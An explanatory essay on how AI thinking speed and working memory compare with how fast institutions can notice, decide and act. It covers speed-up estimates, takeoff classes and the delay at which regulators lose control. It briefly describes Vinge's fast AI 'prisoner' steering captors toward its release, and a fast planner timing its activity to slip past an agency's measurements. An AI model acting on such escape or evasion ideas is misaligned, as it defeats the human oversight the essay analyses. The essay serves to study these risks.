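# AI Thinking Speed, Working Memory and the Pace of Institutional Response

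## What cognitive speed, working memory and institutional response time mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already read far faster than any person, and researchers have long asked what would happen if such systems also planned and reasoned many times faster. If one did a year's planning in four days, could a ministry, a company or a regulator still respond in time if its officials next met in a week?

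That depends on how fast the system thinks, how much it can hold in mind while thinking, and how long the institution takes to respond. Each has a loose and a strict meaning, and writers on the subject often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

### Speed, copies and quality

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three forms that a more-than-human intelligence could take. A speed superintelligence "can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster", according to EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, a glossary entry on a discussion site for effective altruists. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, according to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, vastly exceeds that of any present cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality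 superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and, according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the three forms to a baker who improves by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

Three properties underlie the three forms, and any thinking system has each of them to some degree. Serial speed is how fast one line of thought runs when each step needs the result of the step before. Parallel capacity is how many lines of thought run at once. Quality of thought is how good the reasoning is, regardless of how long it takes, such as whether the system sees an option that others miss or spots the flaw in a plan. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, makes the same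 distinction between serial speed and parallel capacity in terms of hardware. In its account, more computing power can speed up a system's internal processing through depth (more sequential computation) or breadth (more parallel computation).

A thousand copies of a mind at human speed can match one mind at a thousand times human speed only when the work can be split into independent parts. If a regulator has 1,000 licence applications to read, and each takes a day at human speed, either the copies or the fast mind can finish in a day. But if an investigation has 1,000 steps, each a day's work at human speed, and every step depends on the result of the previous one, the fast mind still finishes in a day while the copies need 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years. One copy alone would take just as long, because only one can work at a time.

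Most real tasks fall somewhere between these two. In the reading-group guide's example, a person looking for a fact on the internet would find it ten times sooner if they ran at ten times normal speed, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives examples from computing in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*. Adding up 1,000 numbers takes one processor 999 additions in a row, but many processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Calculating how three bodies move under one another's gravity can't be divided up this way, because each position depends on the positions just before it. Sandberg explains that the longest chain of dependent steps in a task (its critical path) sets a minimum time that adding processors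 can't reduce, which is the source of Amdahl's law on the limits of speed-ups.

Copies also have to spend effort telling one another what they have found. A group has the advantage of combining people with different knowledge and approaches, although the guide points out that one fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

Claims about fast AI often leave unclear whether they rely on serial speed, more copies or better ideas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI systems could spend the equivalent of a million years learning an area of mathematics that people discovered only five years ago. A single system would have to think at 200,000 times human speed to do that. 200,000 systems at human speed could put in the same total hours, but whether they would learn as much depends on how well they can pool what they learn. By Genewein and colleagues' standard,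 an artificial superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A system could meet that standard through better ideas or more copies, without a large advantage in serial speed.

### From clock time to thinking time

The speed-up factor is the clock time a human needs for a piece of mental work divided by the clock time an AI system needs for the same work. Multiplying a period of clock time by this factor gives thinking time, the amount of human-speed thought the system can do in that period. At 100 times human speed, one week of clock time gives 100 weeks of thinking time, or about 1.9 years.

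| Speed-up factor | Thought in one hour | Thought in one week | Clock time for one year of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours | 10 weeks | 36.5 days |
| 100 | 4.2 days | 1.9 years | 3.7 days |
| 1,000 | 42 days | 19 years | 8.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.1 years | 192 years | 53 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 114 years | about 19,000 years | 32 seconds |

These are years of uninterrupted thought, so the 1.9 years in the second row equal more than eight working years for an official who works 2,000 hours a year. But a system that does 1.9 years of thinking in a week still sees only one week of news, sales figures or replies to its letters.

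Bostrom's own illustrations sit at the bottom of the table. His simplest case is a whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular human brain on a computer. In the passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, an emulation at 10,000 times biological speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic holds: eight hours at a million times human speed is a little over 900 years. He also imagines the 10,000-fold mind watching a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. (From a height of one metre it would be nearer to 75 minutes.)

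None of this establishes what speed-up factor a real system would have. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints Bostrom's comparison of components, which puts a neuron's peak rate at about 200 cycles a second and a microprocessor's at about two billion, a ratio of ten million. Because neurons are slow, anything the brain does in under a second can use at most about a hundred sequential steps, and the brain compensates by doing a great deal in parallel. But a machine may need billions of operations to produce a single sentence, so the ratio between components doesn't show how much sooner a machine would have a plan ready.

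Psychologists use "speed" for something narrower. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the tests that psychologists give to people and counts speed as one of ten abilities, but its speed tests cover simple tasks such as reaction time, scanning a page, copying text and basic arithmetic. A high score on them would be little help in estimating how long a system needs to work out a trade policy. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) leaves processing speed off its list of cognitive faculties because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, but it recommends measuring speed on every task. The second approach seems sounder for the question here. It would mean timing the whole task, from request to usable answer, and checking that the answers are equally good.

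### Working memory and what it is not

Working memory is the information a mind can hold and combine at one time while it reasons. A person uses it to carry a digit in mental arithmetic, or to weigh a new objection while remembering the original proposal. Burnell and colleagues define it as the ability to manipulate information internally to achieve a goal, and they group it with planning and self-control. They consider it more than a kind of memory because it also draws on attention and sometimes on reasoning.

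Human working memory holds only "some four or five chunks", according to Bostrom. The psychologist George Miller first estimated seven, give or take two, and Nelson Cowan later revised this to four, give or take one, according to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. Without rehearsal, the contents are lost after 15 to 20 seconds.

A chunk is a group of items that a person treats as a single unit because it means something to them. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* uses the string 911 007 101 123 as an example. It has twelve digits, well beyond what most people can repeat back, but a reader who recognises an emergency number and James Bond has only four things to remember. The number of items people can recall also depends on the material and the method of testing. People manage around eight digits or six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two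 shaded cubes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which Chen and Cowan stopped people from silently rehearsing a list. The participants then recalled about three chunks, however long the list was. Four or five chunks is therefore a fair baseline for ordinary conditions, and perhaps a generous one.

Experts get around the limit by using bigger chunks. *Towards theoretically understanding how long-term memory semantics can support working memory performance* credits stored knowledge with feats such as playing several games of chess at once. A finance minister may hold "last year's pension reform" as one chunk, while a newcomer would need a dozen. But experts still cannot consider many such chunks together. Four items form six pairs and twenty form 190, so a planner with a larger working memory could check many more interactions between parts of a plan without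 breaking it up on paper. Bostrom conjectures that such a mind might intuitively grasp some complex relationships that people handle only by plodding calculation. This conjecture concerns quality of thought as much as memory, and it would apply even to a mind that ran at human speed.

People often compare this baseline with numbers that measure something else, such as the size of a computer's random-access memory (RAM), where it keeps the data its programs are using. A laptop's RAM holds billions of characters, but that figure does not show how many of them a program relates to one another when it reaches a conclusion. Bostrom calls a direct comparison between RAM and human working memory misleading, though he expects digital minds to eventually have larger working memories than humans.

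A context window is the amount of text a language model can take into account in one pass, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It resembles working memory more closely than RAM does, because everything in it is available to the model at once. But a model can have a whole report in its window and still fail to connect a figure on page 3 with a condition on page 200. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how often this happens.

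Recall means getting stored information back when it is needed, from inside the model or from an external store such as a database. Hendrycks and colleagues divide it into storage, the ability to keep what was learned earlier, and retrieval, the ability to find what was kept without making things up. A large context window can hide weak storage. Reynolds (2025) observes in *From Checklists to Clusters* that many current models retain nothing between sessions and rely on long contexts or outside retrieval to imitate persistence.

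In *Retrieval from long-term memory does not bypass working memory*, Mugno and Vickery (2025) asked volunteers to hold items in mind while retrieving something they had learned earlier. Reports of the held items became less accurate, which suggests that recalled information has to pass through the same limited working memory. Even a perfect long-term memory would therefore not by itself let a person think about more things at once. Storage and working memory also need to be distinguished in machines. Genewein and colleagues list "working memory capacity and memorization" as a single advantage of digital systems, but the accomplishment they cite, memorising large parts of the internet, is evidence of storage rather than working memory capacity.

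### The four stages of an institution's response

Institutional response time is the time an organisation takes to notice an event, understand it, decide what to do and act. Sandberg states that an organisation is unlikely to cope if its leadership needs longer to "notice, understand and react" than the challenge takes to evolve. The definition here splits "react" into deciding and acting because the two involve different people and different delays.

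The reading-group guide uses a shop as an example. If someone steals chewing gum from a branch of Target, the American retail chain, an employee can step in as fast as any individual could. The chain doesn't need to do any new thinking, because months or years earlier it wrote the procedures and arranged for someone to be standing there. Suppose thieves then start swapping barcodes at the self-service tills, which no procedure covers. The durations below are illustrative.

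| Stage | A theft the shop has planned for | A method it has not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A guard sees the gum go into a pocket (a second) | A stock count shows unexplained losses (4 weeks) |
| Understand | The guard recognises a theft (a second) | Analysts trace the losses to swapped barcodes (3 weeks) |
| Decide | The guard follows the store's rule (a second) | Managers and lawyers agree on new checks (5 weeks) |
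| Act | The guard steps to the door (a few seconds) | The chain refits its tills and trains staff (14 weeks) |

The same company and staff take seconds for the planned response and half a year for the unplanned one. Sandberg calls the planned kind "cached", meaning that someone worked it out in advance and it only needs a trigger. Japan's earthquake warning system works this way when it stops trains before the seismic wave reaches them. But a cached response depends on its planners' foresight, and a thief with time to study the guard's rule can look for a method it leaves out.

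If the thieves have a planning system that runs at 100 times human speed, the chain's 26 weeks give that system about 50 years of thinking time. The thieves cannot fit 50 years of thefts into those weeks, because they still have to walk into shops and see what happens. Each round of observing, judging, deciding and acting is one decision cycle, and the next cycle starts from new information. Faster thinking shortens the judging and deciding but not the walking. If a cycle takes a week, the thieves can change their method about 26 times before the chain's first countermeasure is in place.

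At that point the chain is fitting its tills with protection against a method the thieves may have dropped months ago. Sandberg compares a slow controller to someone steering a boat who reacts too late and so oversteers, first one way and then the other. He calls the difference in speed between a process and its controllers a "cybernetic gap". "Control gap" is a plainer name for the case where that difference leaves a regulator unable to track the process.

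How quickly an institution must respond depends on the challenge. Sandberg notes that a missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between Moscow and Washington, just enough for the leaders to talk by telephone, and about five between Islamabad and Delhi. The Indian and Pakistani governments would have far less time to decide, even if they could think as fast as the American and Russian ones.

### What kinds of evidence exist

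Much of the case for a decisive speed advantage is theoretical. Bostrom, Sandberg and others assume a speed-up and reason about its consequences. Experimenters can test parts of this reasoning, for instance by giving a model more time to think or more material to remember and scoring the result. Organisations that use AI provide evidence of work done sooner, though quality and staffing usually change at the same time. Financial markets and computer networks have had real emergencies at machine speed, mostly caused by very fast but quite narrow systems. Government records show how long agencies take to make rules and carry out investigations.

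A system's time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress, is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It does not directly measure cognitive speed, working memory or institutional response time. A system with an eight-hour horizon can often finish what would take a professional a working day, but it may need ten minutes or two days to do so. A longer horizon is therefore evidence of ability but not, on its own, of speed.

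No one has yet tested the full claim. A proper test would need an AI that thinks many times faster than people across most kinds of work, without loss of quality. The AI would also have to pursue a plan over months against an institution free to respond. Genewein and colleagues, writing in 2026, still treat superintelligence as a future possibility and leave open how much various bottlenecks would slow its arrival.

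## The theoretical case that faster thinking gives a strategic advantage

Until someone can run that test, the case for a speed advantage rests on argument. It depends on two claims: that machines could think far faster than people, and that a faster thinker would tend to prevail over an otherwise equal but slower one. Most of the published numbers concern the first claim, and they vary by a factor of a million.

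### Fast components and fast thoughts

The usual argument that machines could think faster than people starts from the fact that processors run at 2 GHz and neurons at 200 Hz, a ten-million-fold difference. If a thought is a chain of small steps, and a machine takes each step ten million times faster, it should finish the thought ten million times faster. A passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reprinted by AI Impacts, adds that nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can communicate optically at the speed of light, 2.5 million times faster.

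That follows only if the machine's chain is no longer than the brain's. Let r be the number of machine steps, one after another, that it takes to replace one step in the brain. Then:

speed-up factor = 10,000,000 ÷ r

If r is 1,000, the machine thinks 10,000 times faster than a person. If r is 100,000, it thinks 100 times faster, and if r is ten million, it is no faster. Component speeds alone are not enough to determine r.

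A machine can think more slowly than a person even if its components are much faster than neurons. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. The lower figure comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the retina with computer vision programs. The higher one comes from multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. A single 2 GHz processor that did one operation per cycle would need almost 14 hours to do one second of the brain's work on the lower estimate, and about 19 months on the higher. So even on the lower estimate, a machine with a processor ten million times faster than a neuron could think 50,000 times slower than a person. Engineers close the gap by running huge numbers of operations in parallel, and the machine's speed then depends on how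 well the work divides and how quickly the chips can pass results to one another.

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares calculate that a machine mind could run 10,000 times faster than a human one. They assume that doing the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in series, which they consider generous because biology does most of its computing in parallel. The thousand operations cover only the signal a neuron sends, not the computation that determines whether it fires, though they would be surprised if that computation needed well over a thousand steps in series. They also say they are not predicting what a full simulation of a neuron would take. Their figure is best read as a claim about what physics permits once somebody has the right program.

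Existing systems give a much larger r. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI systems read and write 10 to 100 times faster than people, taking a couple of seconds to read a page and perhaps 20 seconds to write one. If the component ratio is ten million, r for those systems is between 100,000 and a million. This calculation is crude because it treats a whole data centre as one processor, but it gives an idea of how much of the components' speed advantage fails to carry over to reading and writing.

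Another objection is that a lack of speed isn't what keeps machines from being intelligent. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci wrote on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), that people had already built machines far exceeding the mind in computing power and speed, and that these were nowhere near intelligent. The history of computer Go partly supports him. By a simple count of switching events, an ordinary graphics processor of the early 2010s already outpaced the brain, yet no program could beat the best players until 2016, when researchers found better algorithms. But the strategic argument is about speeding up a system that already reasons about as well as a person, so it doesn't require speed to produce intelligence.

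### How large a speed-up writers have assumed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution does because they can try things out in their heads. Other animals adapt mostly by natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. Vinge expected machines that ran these mental simulations much faster than people to open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals.

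Vinge's example is a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that, after some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the captors.

Vinge called a mind that is like a human's but faster "weakly superhuman", and he thought it the less important kind of superhuman mind. He evidently believed that a dog's mind run at very high speed wouldn't reach any human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years, unless someone cleverly rewired it first. Speed alone wouldn't fix a planner's blind spot either. For example, a system that can't tell when a negotiator is bluffing won't learn to by going over the same conversation ten thousand times.

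Bostrom (1997) raised a complication for the dog analogy in *Genius dogs*, a mailing list post. Any person of normal intelligence can act as a universal Turing machine, meaning that with enough scrap paper they can carry out any computation by following written rules. A fast enough human could therefore work through a cleverer mind's program by hand, which no dog could do. This ability is of little practical use. At one operation a second, and using the lower estimate of how many operations the brain performs, a person would take about three million years to simulate one second of thought. At a million times human speed, it would still take about three years.

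Other writers consider a speed-up that grows over time. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave the name "speed explosion" to an argument that Ray Solomonoff had made in 1985 and Yudkowsky in 1996. Suppose that chip designers double computing speed with every two years of work. Once the designers are AI systems running on their own chips, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and an infinite series of doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop the doublings at some point, but he thinks the argument gives some reason to expect speeds far beyond the human range.

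The series would become hard to sustain well before it reached any physical limit on computation, because its tenth doubling would have to take about 34 hours, including manufacture. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, names the time needed to build the computers as one possible bottleneck. If building and installing each generation took three months however fast the designers thought, speed would double about every three months. That would be far faster than the chip industry's usual pace, but it would be steady exponential growth, and the doubling times would not keep shrinking. Yudkowsky later marked his 1996 essay obsolete.

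The assumption that processors keep getting faster has also held up poorly. Bostrom expected human-level AI to become much faster than humans within a few hardware doublings. At 18 months per doubling, the speed-up would be a hundredfold in ten years. But in a 2000 postscript, he noted that IBM's next supercomputer would get its power from massive parallelism rather than dramatically faster processors. Sotala saw the same trend continuing in 2012 and concluded that a computer several orders of magnitude more powerful might run a mind only modestly faster. The extra hardware could instead let the mind follow more trains of thought at once or consider more in each decision, which would increase its parallel capacity and perhaps its working memory.

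Yudkowsky's best-known use of the idea is in a 2008 essay on AI and global risk. He argued that physics would allow a brain a million times faster than ours. He imagined such a mind designing proteins and having laboratories make them and send them by courier. In about a week, it would have its first tools for building at the molecular scale. At that speed, a week is about 19,000 years of thinking time. Most of the week would be spent waiting for laboratories and deliveries, and Yudkowsky suspected that anyone with that long to think would find a quicker way.

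In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of brain emulations, the economist Robin Hanson used a more moderate figure. His typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a person, assuming that the cost of running one rises roughly in line with its speed. Hanson predicted that minds at different speeds would settle into separate social strata. Sandberg gives a reason for this that would also apply to other fast systems. The slowest participant sets the pace of any exchange, so fast systems have an incentive to deal mainly with one another and minimize contact with people.

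The AI researcher Andrew Critch used the component ratio to persuade people of AI risk in 2022. People he talked to kept asking for one specific story of how AI could go wrong, then thought of a way to prevent it and stopped worrying. So he began showing them a slow-motion film of people standing on a station platform, and asked them to imagine AI systems acting ten million times faster than humans for a year. He said people would look more like plants or rocks to such systems. Readers objected that a hundredfold speed-up was far more plausible, and that drones, factories and human collaborators would not move any faster because a computer did. One of them also calculated from the frame rates that the film, in which the people look nearly frozen, probably slowed events by only about 26 times.

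*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes 300,000 copies of an AI system working at about 50 times human thinking speed by September 2027.

| Source | Assumed speed-up factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | 1,000,000 | Thought experiment |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | 1,000,000 | What physics would allow |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Doubles for every two years of thinking time | Past growth in processor speed |
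| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014 | 10,000 and 1,000,000 | Illustrations using brain emulations |
| Hanson, 2016 | About 1,000 | Cost of running emulations |
| Critch, 2022 | 10,000,000 | Transistors against neurons |
| Amodei, 2024 | 10 to 100 | Reading and writing speed of existing systems |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | About 50 | Forecast within a scenario |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | 10,000 | Transistors against neurons, at 1,000 operations a spike |

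Estimates based on transistors or the laws of physics suggest that AI could think 10,000 or more times faster than humans, while Amodei's estimate, based on pages of text, is at most 100 times. The lower figures are a better guide to the next decade or so because they already include all the steps between a transistor and a usable sentence. Even so, a system that reads and writes quickly can't necessarily plan quickly.

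Even the lower speed figures would be enough to cause problems for an institution. At 50 times human speed, a system would have almost four years of thinking time in the four weeks between monthly board meetings. The comparison of people to plants would no longer apply at this speed. A ten-minute speech would last a little over eight hours for such a system, so the speaker would seem slow but still be worth listening to.

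### What a planner does with the extra time

Suppose a company and the agency that regulates it are both planning for the agency's next board meeting, four weeks after the last one. In each planning round, each side gathers the facts, lists its options, works out how the other would respond and chooses. If a round takes the agency's staff a week, they complete four before the meeting. A company with a system that does the same work 100 times faster completes 400, or one every hour and 41 minutes.

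A faster planner could use some of its extra thinking to look further ahead. If each move allows ten possible replies, every extra step multiplies the number of branches by ten, so a hundredfold speed-up adds only two steps and a millionfold speed-up adds six. A planner with the judgement to discard seven of the ten replies unexamined would gain four steps from the same hundredfold speed-up, so judging well what to ignore can help as much as a large increase in speed.

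The system could use other rounds to rehearse. The company's human lawyers might hold one practice hearing, whereas the system could simulate the hearing for each board member, answer the objections it expects and look for weaknesses in its answers. How much this helps depends on how well the system predicts the board members. If it has the wrong idea of the chairman, four hundred rehearsals may make the company more confident without making it better prepared.

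The extra speed is most clearly useful when something changes. Suppose a newspaper publishes a damaging leak the day before the meeting. The agency's staff have no time for another round and will probably go in with the plan they had. The company's system has time for 14 rounds using the new information. If nothing changes, most of the 400 rounds go over facts that the first few already covered.

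Sotala argues that even a small speed advantage accumulates. A mind that runs 10% faster gains more than an extra month each year, which he says would let it outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources. But this holds only where thinking time is the main limit on both sides. If a company is waiting for a laboratory result or a judge's ruling, an extra month of thought may give it no advantage.

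### When speed is worth having

Sandberg observes that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. Speed has value only relative to something else, such as a deadline, a rival or a process that someone is trying to steer.

If a task has a deadline, the big gain from speed comes from becoming fast enough to meet it. In Sandberg's example, a car's navigation system needs to plan a route within minutes. Computers could do that in the 1990s, and doing it faster since then has only been convenient. Driving the car requires decisions within seconds, and he says computers became fast enough for that in 2006. An airbag's control unit has to respond within 15 to 30 milliseconds. Similarly, a lobbying firm that can answer a proposed amendment before the vote has an advantage over one that can't, but cutting its response time from two hours to one may make no difference.

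Sandberg takes from Bostrom the principle that the value of a discovery is the value of having the solution sooner than it would otherwise have arrived, which makes early discovery worth less than it seems. If a company's system finds a tax loophole in January that its rivals' accountants would have found in March, the company gains only two months' use of it, even if the system did a century's worth of thinking to find it. Two months can still decide a winner-take-all contest, such as a race for a patent. Over a whole field of research, the gap could be much larger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months.

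The third source of value, which Sandberg calls a "cybernetic feedback shift", matters most for institutions. When a controller becomes fast enough to follow an unstable process, the process can become stable quite suddenly, as happened when engineers fitted steam engines with governors that adjusted the steam supply automatically. A stable process can also become unstable if it speeds up and the controller doesn't. A control gap then opens because the controller can't detect the current state soon enough or can't work out a response in time.

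His political example is an empire with a rebellious province. If the army takes longer to arrive from the capital than the rebels need to dig in, the empire can't hold together. Rulers have traditionally dealt with this by letting local governors act on their own authority. Sandberg thinks faster computing strengthens the case for doing so, but with the risk that governors can also break away faster. He also points out that states gain from speed. A police force that can find a person in real time has quite different powers from one that has to send requests between offices. An account of faster thinking should therefore cover states as well as companies and hostile AI systems.

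### Boyd's decision cycle

Military writers made an older version of the argument. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a contest between decision cycles of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (the OODA loop). He drew on the air war in Korea, where American F-86 pilots did well against MiG-15s that could climb faster and turn more tightly. Boyd attributed this partly to the F-86's better view and quicker controls, which let pilots see what was happening and switch manoeuvres sooner.

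A side that completes its cycle faster can, in Boyd's phrase, get inside its opponent's loop. The barcode thieves would be inside the retail chain's loop if they changed their method before the refitted tills were ready. The chain would then be observing a situation that its own outdated response had partly created, and its picture of the thieves would become steadily less accurate.

Boyd gave most weight to orientation, the step in which people interpret what they see in the light of experience, culture and new information. If a side misreads the situation, thinking faster will only lead it to the wrong action sooner. Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer who wrote a study of Boyd's thought, *Science, Strategy and War* (2007), considers the common reading of Boyd, that the faster side wins, too narrow.

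The analogy between fighter pilots and institutions also has problems. Two fighter pilots have similar aims, fight within the same few minutes and see the results of each move almost at once. A ministry runs many decision cycles of different lengths, from a press office that answers within the hour to a department that revises its rules once a decade, and it can sometimes win by refusing to respond. The idea is also hard to test, because after any defeat someone can say that the loser's loop was too slow. It is more useful as an explanation of how a side could use a speed advantage than as evidence that speed usually decides the outcome.

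### How late a correction can be

Control theory gives a more exact idea of how much delay a regulator can afford. Let x be the distance between a process and the level the regulator wants, for instance the number of fraudulent accounts above what a bank can tolerate. Left alone, x grows at a rate a. The regulator pushes back in proportion to the problem, with strength k, but it works from a reading that is T days old:

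dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T)

To see whether the regulator succeeds, try a solution that changes at a constant rate s, so that x is proportional to e^(st). Putting this into the equation gives s = a − k·e^(−sT). When change is slow, e^(−sT) is close to 1 − sT, and the equation rearranges to:

s ≈ −(k − a) ÷ (1 − kT)

The problem shrinks if s is negative. This requires k to be larger than a, or the correction never catches up with the growth. But kT must also stay below 1, because a regulator that reacts strongly to old readings overshoots in one direction and then the other. Both conditions can hold only if **aT is below 1**. The exact solution allows a somewhat stronger correction, with an upper limit on k between 1/T and 1.57/T, but leads to the same condition.

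If the fraudulent accounts double every 7 days, a is 0.099 per day and T must be under about 10 days. In general, the limit is 1.44 times the doubling time. Those 10 days must cover noticing, understanding, deciding and acting, so a board that meets every four weeks is too slow. If faster AI cut the doubling time to one day, the limit would fall to about 35 hours.

Regulators would be unwise to operate close to the limit. With a delay of 5 days, the bank can bring the problem under control by removing anywhere from 10% to 25% a day of the excess measured five days earlier. With a delay of 9 days, the range shrinks to between 9.9% and 11.7%. Few organisations could set their response that precisely, particularly when they are unsure how fast the problem is growing.

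The model leaves out several things that would help the regulator. Fraudsters eventually run out of victims, so growth slows. A regulator with a good forecast can respond to the predicted level of fraud instead of a past level, which allows a longer delay. Some responses also aren't proportional to the size of the problem. If the bank can freeze every new account, it can wait 30 days and still stop the fraud, provided it can survive fraud nearly 20 times the original size and the freeze still works by then.

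Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It lets the correction grow as large as the problem requires, whereas a real agency may have 50 inspectors and no budget for more. It also assumes that the process doesn't react to the agency. An opponent with a fast planning system could pause its activity on the days when the agency takes its readings, or change its method as soon as the correction starts to work. The 10-day figure is therefore useful as a warning about scale, but not as a safe deadline.

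### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

Bostrom applies the same comparison to AI as a whole. He defines a takeoff as the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In his conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge had sorted such transitions only by length, into soft takeoffs that last years and hard ones that are over very quickly. Bostrom's three classes also have rough lengths, but Sandberg explains that they differ in which human reactions remain possible.

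| Takeoff | Rough length | Responses that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Considered ones: governments can study the problem, pass laws, negotiate treaties and correct their mistakes |
| Moderate | Months or years | Hurried ones: little time for deep deliberation, but governments can improvise or carry out plans they prepared earlier |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost none: human decisions come too late, so the outcome depends on what was already in place |

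The speed of a takeoff is separate from the speed at which an AI system thinks. A system that thought 100 times as fast as a human could still take decades to transform the world if it had to wait for factories and experiments. A system that thought no faster than a person could cause a rapid takeoff if its owners made a million copies. Sandberg (2018) called it conjectural whether the most abrupt kind of takeoff could happen.

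Since the classes depend on what people can still do, the same transition may fall into different classes for different institutions. An eight-month transition would be a moderate takeoff for a government that has already agreed on who may order a data centre to shut down and has practised giving the order. It would be a fast takeoff for a parliament that needs two years to pass its first law on the subject.

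## Theoretical limits on what faster thinking can gain

When a parliament takes two years to pass a law, everyone whose plans depend on it has to wait, including an AI system that could have drafted it in a minute. Most plans contain periods when the planner can only wait for a reply, a delivery or a test result. Other parts of a plan consist of thinking, but some of them improve very little even with a thousand times more thought.

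### Waiting

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the effect of waiting in computer design. Many people at the time expected the next big gains to come from linking processors together. Amdahl (1967) objected that about 40% of the instructions that programs executed were housekeeping, such as managing data, and that machines apparently had to work through these in sequence. Even if engineers cut the housekeeping as far as he thought feasible, he expected it to limit the speedup to a factor of five to seven.

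His paper had no equations, but engineers now usually state Amdahl's law as a formula. If a share p of a task runs k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

speed-up of the whole task = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/k)

The result stays below 1 ÷ (1 − p), however large k becomes. Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the example of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. Making that function infinitely fast would make the whole program only four times faster.

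The same arithmetic applies to planning. Suppose a company needs 100 days to move production to a new supplier, and its managers spend 40 of those days thinking and 60 waiting for samples, a permit and a bank's decision.

| Thinking speed | Days of thought | Days of waiting | Total days | Speed-up of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40 | 60 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 times | 4 | 60 | 64 | 1.56 |
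| 100 times | 0.4 | 60 | 60.4 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 times | 0.04 | 60 | 60.04 | 1.67 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 60 | 60 | 1.67 |

If a project takes 40 days of thinking and 60 days of waiting, the first tenfold speed-up in thinking saves 36 days, the second saves 3.6 days, and the third saves less than nine hours. A human team that cut the waiting to 20 days would finish on the same day as a system that thought infinitely fast but waited the full 60.

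A 1.66-fold speedup can still matter. An agency that takes 80 days to respond would be in time to stop the human managers but almost three weeks too late to stop the fast system. The system can also think while it waits for the bank. At 100 times human speed, 60 days gives it more than 16 years of thinking time, so it can prepare a response to every decision the bank might make, even though it can't learn the actual decision early.

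John Gustafson, who worked on parallel computing at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, thought people were misusing Amdahl's law. His group ran three engineering programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was serial, so Amdahl's formula predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021. These were higher because the group gave the larger machine a larger problem. Gustafson argued that people normally use a faster computer this way, keeping the running time about the same and doing more work, such as running a physical simulation on a finer grid.

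A company could do the same by keeping its 100-day deadline. The 40 days of thinking would then contain 4,000 days of human-speed thought, or about 11 years. By Gustafson's measure, the system would get through 40.6 times as much work as the human team in the same period. The figure of 1.66 is lower because it measures how much faster the original plan would be finished. A finer grid usually makes a simulation more accurate, but it is much less certain that 11 years of thought would produce a better plan than 40 days.

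### Distance, machinery and faint signals

No signal can travel faster than light. Sandberg points out that communication, unlike computation, is already close to this physical limit, since optical fibre carries signals at about 70% of the speed of light. A message sent by fibre from London to New York and back takes at least 53 milliseconds. For a system that thinks 100 times faster than a person, that delay would be like a five-second wait for a person, and at a million times human speed it would be like a wait of almost 15 hours.

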